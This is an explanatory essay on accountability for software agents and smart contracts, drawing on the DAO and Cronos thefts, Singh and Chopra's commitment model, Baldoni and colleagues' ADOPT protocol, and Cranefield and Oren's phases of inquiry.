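Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, warned its users during the theft. He explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker called "split" again from inside the first call, collecting ether many times in a single transaction. It was like a bank customer withdrawing the same balance repeatedly before the cashier recorded the first withdrawal.

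In an open letter that Fortune quoted, someone claiming to be the attacker wrote that they had "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether by using a feature of the code. The writer had a point by the only standard the DAO had. Singh and Chopra describe the standard of correctness for a smart contract as "whatever executes", and the program had executed the withdrawals. A compact could have stated separately that each investor may withdraw a share only once, and software could then have reported the extra withdrawals as violations.

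The attacker could not take the ether out of the new fund for at least 27 days or so, which gave other users time to respond. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official specification, describes their change as a one-off edit to the balances of a list of accounts, which included the DAO and its offshoots. Earlier transactions stayed on the ledger, so Singh and Chopra are mistaken in saying that those users discarded legitimate transactions along with the theft. The edit moved about 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners, who run the computers that extend the ledger, had adopted it. Some users rejected the edit and kept the old version going, which left two Ethereums.

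Honest users therefore lost less than Singh and Chopra suggest, but the pair's main point still holds. The code was supposed to determine who owned the ether, but people ended up deciding it by a procedure they had to improvise.

The operators of another blockchain, Cronos, did later discard honest transactions. In August 2026 an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token about a hundredfold within minutes, then used the token as security to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service, according to *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026). The operators halted the ledger and restored it to the last block before the attack, which erased an hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. They recovered about $111.2 million, but not the $9.19 million that had already left Cronos.

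White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, puts the loans lower, at more than $75 million. White explains that halting the ledger was relatively easy because it had few operators, and the exchange Crypto.com controlled many of them. In 2020 Singh and Chopra suspected that it would be unfair to discard an hour of a whole country's commerce to save $50 million.

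These thefts show the danger of having no standard except the code, but they don't show that a compact would have protected the money. Software that only reports violations would not have stopped the DAO's attacker, and a right to demand an explanation is little use against someone nobody can find. Compacts are better suited to organisations that know who their members are. A compact could also state in advance who may reverse a payment in an emergency and who they must answer to for doing so.

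### A discount quote with three endings

Singh and Chopra work through their alternative with an ordinary sale. Meryl sells through a marketplace, such as an arts fair, and offers Custer a discount if he orders and pays quickly. They write her offer as a practical commitment from seller to buyer, which can be in five states:

| State | What puts the commitment in that state |
|---|---|
| Created | Meryl gives Custer a quote |
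| Triggered | Within 10 minutes of the quote, Custer orders and pays at least 90% of the quoted price times the quantity |
| Expired | The 10 minutes pass without an order and a sufficient payment |
| Fulfilled | Meryl ships the goods within five days of the payment |
| Violated | Custer has ordered and paid in time, but the five days pass without a shipment |

Only Meryl can create the commitment, so nobody else can bind her. Custer then chooses whether to trigger it, and if he does, Meryl chooses whether to fulfil it. Singh and Chopra call a triggered commitment "detached" and a fulfilled one "discharged".

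Suppose, with invented dates and prices, that Meryl quotes $50 a print and Custer orders four. The full price is $200, so he must pay at least 0.90 × $50 × 4 = $180. The sale could go in three ways:

| Event | Custer pays late | Meryl ships on time | Meryl does not ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 4 May, 10:00 | 4 May, 10:00 | 4 May, 10:00 |
| Order for four prints | 4 May, 10:03 | 4 May, 10:03 | 4 May, 10:03 |
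| Payment of $180 | 4 May, 10:12 | 4 May, 10:06 | 4 May, 10:06 |
| Shipment | None | 7 May, 15:00 | None |
| Final state | Expired on 4 May at 10:10 | Fulfilled on 7 May at 15:00 | Violated on 9 May at 10:06 |

If Custer pays two minutes after Meryl's commitment to ship expires, he cannot hold her to account for not shipping. But she has his $180, and the compact doesn't require her to return it. A designer who traces this history will notice the gap and can add a commitment to refund late payments.

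If Meryl ships on time, she has nothing to explain about the shipment. If the prints turn out to be forgeries, Custer would need a different rule, such as a dialectical commitment that they are genuine.

If Meryl does not ship, Custer can demand an explanation from her as soon as the five days are over. He can also demand a refund from the marketplace, which commits in Singh and Chopra's compact to refund a buyer's payment within two days if a seller violates the discount commitment. Custer should have his $180 back by 10:06 on 11 May. If he doesn't, the marketplace has violated its own commitment and must answer to him too.

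The refund depends on the violation, not on whether Meryl was at fault. If a flood in her workshop stopped her from shipping, the explanation may let her stay in the marketplace, but Custer still gets his money back. The marketplace would bear the cost, so it would probably also want sellers to commit to reimbursing it.

The refund rule works because the software treats a violation as an event like any other, so one rule can refer to a violation of another. A rule can also depend on the number of violations. In the *Custard* example, the vault company promises patients that it will declare another company "out of compliance" if that company forwards their data without permission more than twice in a year.

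If Meryl finally ships the prints on 12 May, her commitment remains violated, because Chopra and Singh designed Custard so that events stay on the record once they occur.

In *Supplementary Material*, Singh and Chopra ran a similar rule on a working prototype. The buyer had to pay within two days of an offer, and the seller then had two days to deliver. In the test data, the buyer paid for a $30 artwork and a $1,000 scooter on 11 March 2019. The seller delivered the artwork on 12 March and the scooter on 18 March. The software classed the artwork order as fulfilled and the scooter order as violated from 13 March, when the deadline passed. The test shows that software can work out these states from recorded events, but it used only two made-up orders and doesn't show how real traders would behave.

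A commitment is violated only when it is too late to fulfil it, so without a deadline Meryl could go on saying that the prints were about to ship. A single forbidden act violates a prohibition, which counts as fulfilled only when the act is no longer possible.

### Patients waiting for a bed

Chopra and Singh also apply their method to the hospital that Abraham and Reddy studied, which had 50,000 emergency visits a year. The study followed patients transferred from the emergency department to the neurosciences department. A third department, Inpatient Access, assigned the beds.

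On paper, the process had six steps, starting with a physician's order and ending with the patient's transfer. Chopra and Singh point out that a diagram of these steps does not show who is accountable to whom if a physician orders a transfer and the patient never moves. They list ten coordination problems from the study and propose requirements to address each one.

One problem was that the records software did not alert nurses when a physician ordered a transfer. Nurses had to keep checking, and some learned of an order only when Inpatient Access told them a bed was ready. Chopra and Singh propose that the IT operator commit to the hospital to notify departments of transfer orders. The operator would then have to set up the software to send alerts, and would answer for it if no alert arrived.

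Delays also occurred when the emergency department's charge nurse was ready to report on a patient but the neurosciences charge nurse was not ready to listen. Patients could spend hours longer than necessary in the emergency department, and by the time the two nurses spoke, the emergency nurse had sometimes forgotten important details. Chopra and Singh propose that the neurosciences department authorise the emergency department to upload its report at any time. A second requirement commits the emergency department to upload the report "in a timely manner". Software could not check for violations of that commitment until the hospital replaced those words with a number of minutes.

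In other cases patients arrived in neurosciences unannounced. Emergency staff could see free beds in the tracking system and sometimes arranged a transfer without telling Inpatient Access. They had a reason to hide the transfer, because once Inpatient Access knew about a bed, it could mark the bed as dirty, and somebody then had to clean it immediately. Chopra and Singh propose that both departments commit to notifying Inpatient Access of every transfer. This would give Inpatient Access grounds to complain about a hidden transfer but would not remove the staff's reason for hiding one.

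Chopra and Singh modelled their redesign from a published study and report no trial of it, so nobody knows whether it would shorten the wait for a bed. They acknowledge that the problems may persist, since nobody can force autonomous parties to meet their requirements. They expect the benefit to come from people knowing what others may expect of them.

Their two versions of the exercise also reach different answers from the same study. In 2014 they made individual nurses answer to the hospital for reporting free beds, while the later version makes the whole neurosciences department answer. For overwork, they first had the hospital commit to monitoring workloads, then gave employees the power to decline assignments. The method requires a designer to name somebody who must answer for each requirement, but choosing the right person takes judgment. If nurses skip a report because their shift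 is ending, a department can change the rota, but an individual nurse probably can't.

### Events that both parties can see

Chopra and Singh say that both parties should be able to observe whatever a requirement mentions. Custer needs to be able to find out whether Meryl has shipped the prints so that he knows when to complain, and Meryl needs to see his payment to know that her five days have begun.

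A ledger entry does not prove that the event happened. In the prototype, the seller's own program records deliveries, so a seller would appear to have fulfilled the commitment after entering a delivery that never took place. The rule could rely on the buyer's confirmation instead, but a dishonest buyer could withhold it. A courier's record is safer because neither party writes it. Singh and Chopra suggest that an organisation's rules should state what counts as evidence. In their medical example, a tumour counts as benign when the hospital's tumour board declares it benign.

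Some requirements fail the condition no matter how good the records are. To reduce conflicts over beds, Chopra and Singh propose that everyone in the hospital commit to the patient to act in the patient's best interests. A patient in the emergency department cannot see two departments arguing over a bed, and the departments may sincerely disagree about what is best. A requirement to list every free bed within 15 minutes would cover less, but the hospital could check it.

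Making an event visible can also burden the account-giver. The owner of the holiday flat could enforce the rule on overnight guests by installing face recognition, an option Singh and Chopra mention. Guests could still break the rule, but even those who kept it would be on camera throughout their holiday. If the owner's real worry is damage, a rule about the state of the flat at check-out would need no camera and would let guests decide who stays the night.

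## From accepting a task to answering for its failure

Even when a rule specifies who must answer for a result, it can be unclear who is responsible for a failure, because the agent that failed may have depended on someone else's work. Baldoni and colleagues illustrated this problem with another story about a painter and designed a procedure for accepting tasks that partly solves it.

### Dark walls

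Carol wants to renovate a room with very old walls. She hires Bob, a bricklayer, to fill and smooth the walls, and Alice, a painter, to paint them white afterwards. Bob has an open tin of a new, dark filler, and he uses it because nobody has told him what colour to use. The next day Alice sees the dark walls and realises she will need twice as much paint as she expected.

All three have a defence. Alice promised a white room, but she had no reason to expect dark filler, because most bricklayers use white. Carol organised the work and perhaps should have checked that everyone could do their part, but she did not choose the filler. Bob chose it, but he had no reason to think that the colour mattered. Bill was to blame when he blackened Ted's walls at night, whereas Alice's problem arose because three people who meant to cooperate had made different assumptions and had not mentioned them.

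### Five principles

Baldoni and colleagues set out five principles that a system of software agents must follow if anyone is to work out who is accountable. They consider the principles necessary but not sufficient:

1. Everything that agents may have to account for happens within one organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role defined there.
3. Before taking on a role, the agent must know all the powers that come with it.
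4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. Before accepting a goal, an agent may state what it needs to achieve it, and the organisation may accept or reject these "provisions".

The first principle keeps inquiries manageable, since investigators don't have to trace causes back through other organisations. The last two matter most to Alice. They rest on the idea that an organisation cannot look inside an agent to see what it can do, so if the organisation simply assigns a goal, the agent may be unable to achieve it.

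An agent that is allowed to state its needs also bears the risk of leaving something out. If it accepts an impossible goal and asks for too little, it is accountable for the failure, because by accepting it implied that the goal was possible. This is demanding, since no painter lists every condition a job depends on, such as a sound ceiling. An organisation could reduce the burden by publishing standard conditions for each kind of work, so that agents need to state only unusual ones.

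Baldoni and colleagues add that the first agent to fail in a sequence is also accountable for the later goals that depended on its work. If Bob never turned up, he would have to answer for the unpainted room as well as the unfilled walls. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth principle, because Bob never agreed to paint anything. Baldoni and colleagues limit the rule to consequences that follow from an agent's known place in the sequence, so it would apply to Bob only if he knew Alice was waiting for him.

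### Taking on a role

ADOPT, short for "accountability-driven organization programming technique", turns these principles into a fixed exchange of messages between an agent and an organisation. Some of the messages create commitments, which Baldoni and colleagues write as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. A commitment, like Meryl's discount offer, can be triggered, fulfilled or violated, or it can expire. The creditor can also release the debtor from it.

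In the first phase, the organisation announces a role and its powers. An agent that offers to take the role creates

C1 = C(agent, organisation, the organisation accepts the offer, the agent makes commitment C2 for every power of the role).

For each power, C2 is

C2 = C(agent, organisation, the agent commits to someone to use the power, the agent uses it).

Suppose Bob's role gives him the power to order materials, and he promises Alice that he will order some. If he doesn't, he has to answer to the organisation as well as to Alice.

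| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the role | Organisation | None |
| Declines the role | Agent | None |
| Offers to take the role | Agent | Creates C1 |
| Rejects the offer | Organisation | C1 expires |
| Accepts the offer | Organisation | Triggers C1 |
| Confirms that it has taken the role | Agent | Creates C2 for each power and fulfils C1 |
| Reports that it could not take the role | Agent | Violates C1 |

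### Agreeing to a goal

An agent that has a role does not yet have any goals to answer for. The second phase settles those one at a time, using three more commitments:

- C3 = C(agent, organisation, the organisation accepts the provisions and requests the goal, the agent agrees to pursue it)
- C4 = C(organisation, agent, the organisation requests the goal and the agent agrees, the organisation supplies the provisions)
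- C5 = C(agent, organisation, the organisation has supplied the provisions, the agent achieves the goal)

| Message | Sender | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a goal | Organisation | – | – | – |
| Declines the goal | Agent | – | – | – |
| Offers to pursue it, given certain provisions | Agent | Created | – | – |
| Rejects the provisions | Organisation | Released | – | – |
| Accepts the provisions | Organisation | – | Created | – |
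| Requests the goal | Organisation | Triggered | – | – |
| Refuses the request | Agent | Violated | Released | – |
| Agrees to the request | Agent | Fulfilled | Triggered | Created |
| Reports that it could not supply the provisions | Organisation | – | Violated | Expired |
| Confirms the provisions | Organisation | – | Fulfilled | Triggered |
| Reports failure | Agent | – | – | Violated |
| Reports success | Agent | – | – | Fulfilled |

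The organisation accepts the provisions before it requests the goal because supplying them can take a lot of resources, and it wants the agent's final decision before committing those resources. The agent can therefore refuse at two points. It can decline the goal at the start without having to explain why. If it refuses after the organisation has accepted its terms and requested the goal, it violates C3 and has to explain itself, but ADOPT does not prevent the refusal.

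### Who answers for the room

ADOPT is easy to apply to Alice's story, with Carol as the organisation, although Baldoni and colleagues do not do so themselves. Alice might offer to paint the room on condition that the walls are pale.

| What happens | Violated | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice declines the job at the start | None | Nobody |
| Alice asks for pale walls, Carol accepts, and Bob leaves them dark | C4 | Carol, to Alice |
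| Alice asks for pale walls and gets them, but does not paint | C5 | Alice, to Carol |
| Alice asks for nothing, finds dark walls and does not paint | C5 | Alice, to Carol |
| Alice asks for nothing, finds dark walls and buys the extra paint | None | Nobody |

If Carol has to answer to Alice, whether she can hold Bob accountable in turn depends on what he accepted. He has violated his own C5 if he agreed to use pale filler, but if he agreed only to fill the walls, he has done what he accepted. So once Alice has asked for pale walls, Carol has a good reason to mention the colour to Bob before he opens the tin. Prompting this kind of clarification may be ADOPT's main practical benefit, since it can expose a mistaken assumption while there is still time to correct it.

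If Alice asks for nothing and then doesn't paint, she owes Carol an explanation, but the dark filler is a good one. Carol may well decide that Alice was not at fault.

ADOPT covers only positive accountability, which is accountability for doing what one is expected to do. Baldoni and colleagues leave negative accountability, for not getting in other people's way, to later work. An agent such as Bob could therefore achieve every goal it had accepted and still ruin a colleague's work without violating a commitment. An organisation that uses ADOPT would need separate prohibitions against such interference.

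### Reports that lead to repairs

Even if Carol knows who must answer, her walls are still dark. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) addresses how to recover from a failure. In its example, an agent cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Penalising the agent would do little good, because it may have tried its best. It needs a way to report the tree to someone who can deal with it.

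*Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) proposes "accountability agreements", which specify who may ask whom for an account, about which task and under what circumstances. The account-giver need not carry out the task. For example, a bakery's customers may ask the owner, Harold, about the baking once they have placed an order. Harold may not do the baking himself, so he needs the right to ask his employees. Each chain of agreements has to end with whoever is responsible for the step being asked about, or Harold will not have a reliable account to give.

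Recovery takes three steps: a request for an account, the account itself and a "treatment" that acts on it. In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) programmed these steps for a production cell in which five robots move metal plates through a press. When the supplier announces a delay, the robot that loads the press requests the number of remaining plates from the feed belt. It slows production to 70% of normal speed if five to ten plates remain, slows it to 30% if two to four remain, and stops if one or none remain. If the table that lifts the plates breaks down, the robot requests a report of which of the table's two motors has failed, requests a repair and pauses production.

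A report may have to pass through several levels before it reaches someone who can act on it. In *Accountability and Agents for Engineering Business Processes*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues describe a company where a customer's problem goes from an account manager to first-level support, then to second-level support and finally to a software developer. In the original process, each level may wait forever for an answer from the next. In the revised process, a level that has heard nothing for a day cancels its request and explains the failure to the level above. If first-level support does not answer the account manager, the manager asks the customer to call again, so the customer at least knows that nobody is working on the problem.

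In the 2021 design, the organisation obliges the agent that handles a report to deal with the failure but lets it decide how. The account-taker has less freedom, because the software blocks requests from agents that have no right to ask or that ask in the wrong circumstances. Baldoni and colleagues thus regulate the conduct of the agent that does the work but regiment the questions others may put to it, which gives the account-giver some protection against an account-taker that would ask about everything.

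These accounts contain much less than the explanation a nurse might give a hospital. Reporting the number of plates on a belt doesn't justify anything, and no one judges the belt. Baldoni and colleagues leave out justification and judgement deliberately, because they want to separate accountability from blame. Like Chopra and Singh, they also worry that a penalty can replace the explanation, though an organisation can require both.

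Baldoni and colleagues prove that a process with a suitable recovery step can end acceptably after a failure, as long as the recovery step does not fail. A designer can add a second recovery step in case the first fails, then a third, but cannot keep adding them indefinitely.

### Whether to ask

Cranefield and Oren think this work provides a practical way to implement the information phase of accountability, in which the account-giver reports what happened. They are also interested in what the account-taker does before and after receiving the report, starting with the decision to ask for one.

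For the passenger whose taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late, a complaint might take an hour, worth $30, and have a one in five chance of success (the numbers here are invented). If the passenger could recover only a $50 fare, the expected refund is $10 and the complaint is not worth making. If the delay caused the passenger to miss a $600 flight and the company might refund it, the expected refund is $120 and the complaint is worth making.

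This calculation leaves out the effects on other people. If a complaint led the company to improve its estimates, saving each of 1,000 later passengers $1, it would be worth making even over a $50 fare. But the passenger who spends the hour complaining gets almost none of that benefit. Cranefield and Oren include such wider benefits in the decision, along with wider costs such as running a court or an ombudsman's office. They admit that predictions of the benefits are often speculative. An organisation can avoid some of the guesswork with a norm that requires an inquiry after certain failures, such as any crash.

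The decision also depends on what counts as a failure. Cranefield and Oren suggest that an account-taker should ask whether a result was good enough, not whether it was the best possible, and should revise that standard as it learns what is achievable. Somebody also has to check who sets the standard. A driver who sets it by estimating an arrival in 20 to 60 minutes will rarely have to explain being late, but the estimate is of little use to the passenger.

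### A remedy that causes the next failure

In the earthquake story, three inquiries follow one another within days:

| Failure | Who investigates | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies arrive hours late | The operator | A norm ruled out a mapping flight because the map was only two hours old | Send supplies by air, allow mapping flights once a map is an hour old, and map more often for a week by postponing maintenance |
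| A drone crashes in the cold | The operator's supervisor | The battery check ignored temperature | Give every drone a new battery check |
| Several mapping drones stop working | The operator's supervisor | The operator had postponed their maintenance | Require operators to consult a technician before reducing maintenance |

The first inquiry correctly identifies a bad norm, but the operator then mistakenly chooses a remedy without asking a technician what would happen if the drones flew more and had fewer checks. The new limit on the age of maps probably added to the drones' workload too, since a two-hour-old map now justified a special flight.

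In Cranefield and Oren's account, "what if" questions belong to the debating phase and help the account-taker find out how to improve results. The operator could have used them to test the remedy as well as to understand the failure. The operator began as the account-taker but also became an account-giver. If nobody had been entitled to question the operator, the supervisor might have blamed the drones again.

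In the judgment phase, the account-taker first decides whether the account-giver is liable for the poor result, and then whether anything needs to change. These decisions are easy to confuse. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a tribunal may find that a contractor who followed every safety regulation has no case to answer and still recommend extra precautions, and the same applies to the supply robot.

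A remedy of this kind works only if the agent can adopt it. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, therefore want an accountable agent to be able to change its plans, its norms and even its way of choosing between plans when an inquiry calls for it. But anyone who could pose as the account-taker could then rewrite the agent, so the agent would need to check who is asking for the change and whether they have the authority to make it.

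### The growth of paperwork

Each of the three inquiries adds or tightens a requirement without removing any. Cranefield and Oren compare this with a common complaint among university staff that they must submit more and more documents for approval because their universities do not trust them to follow procedures competently. They expect the same problem when software agents hold others to account, and they recommend applying remedies only to agents that have proved to need them.

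Requiring approval restricts what agents can do as well as delaying them. An operator who must consult a technician can still ignore the advice, postpone maintenance and answer for it later, whereas university staff who need approval cannot go ahead without it. If organisations respond to one failure after another by requiring approval, a system that lets agents act first can become one that makes them ask permission. Every inquiry would take place after the event, yet the agents would have fewer options than when they started. This is a serious problem for the argument that accountability leaves future actions unrestricted because it concerns only the past.

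An organisation can slow this process by giving each new rule an end date. In the story, the operator ordered more frequent mapping for only a week, but the rule about consulting a technician has no end date. If it did, somebody would have to show that the consultations were preventing failures before renewing it.

### From working code to a proposed test

Baldoni and colleagues implemented ADOPT in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents, the environment they share and the organisations they belong to. They added an "accountability board" that records every offer, acceptance, refusal and reported result.

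They tested it on an example in which Giacomo is building a house and decides, after hiring a plumbing company, that he also wants air conditioning. In ordinary JaCaMo, he could assign this goal to the company even though the company's program contains no plan for achieving it. Baldoni and colleagues could not then say whether the company, Giacomo or the system should answer for the failure. With the board, the company can decline the goal, or accept it on condition that the walls are built first. If Giacomo accepts that condition, he has to answer if the walls are not built, and the company has to answer if they are built but it does not install the air conditioning.

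The board gathers the evidence for an inquiry but does not conduct one. It also relies on the parties' own reports, so it would record the air conditioning as installed if the company falsely said so. Baldoni and colleagues use formal logic to state the properties that ADOPT should have, but they argue only informally that it has them.

They and their co-workers have also programmed requests, accounts and treatments in JaCaMo. *Distributing Responsibilities for Exception Handling in JaCaMo*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, presents a related extension for handling exceptions, which are events that interrupt a normal process. Baldoni and colleagues say that accountability adds no significant computing overhead, though they give no timings. The programs show that the method can run on small examples with agents written for the purpose, but not how it would work between companies that write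 their own agents and have reasons to mislead each other.

Cranefield and Oren have proposed the later stages but have not built an agent that decides when to start an inquiry, questions others and chooses remedies. They suggest that large language models might advise on debates, judgments and remedies, which can require more creativity than calculation, but researchers would first have to deal with the models' tendency to make things up.

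They also propose a simulated test, perhaps based on the earthquake. Researchers would first test single skills, such as judging whether an account soundly explains what happened, noticing that two agents have different beliefs about the world, and choosing a remedy. They would then run a whole organisation while gradually making its environment harder and changing its goals and norms, to see whether accountability helped the agents adapt. A second run in which no agent could demand an account would show whether the inquiries were worthwhile.
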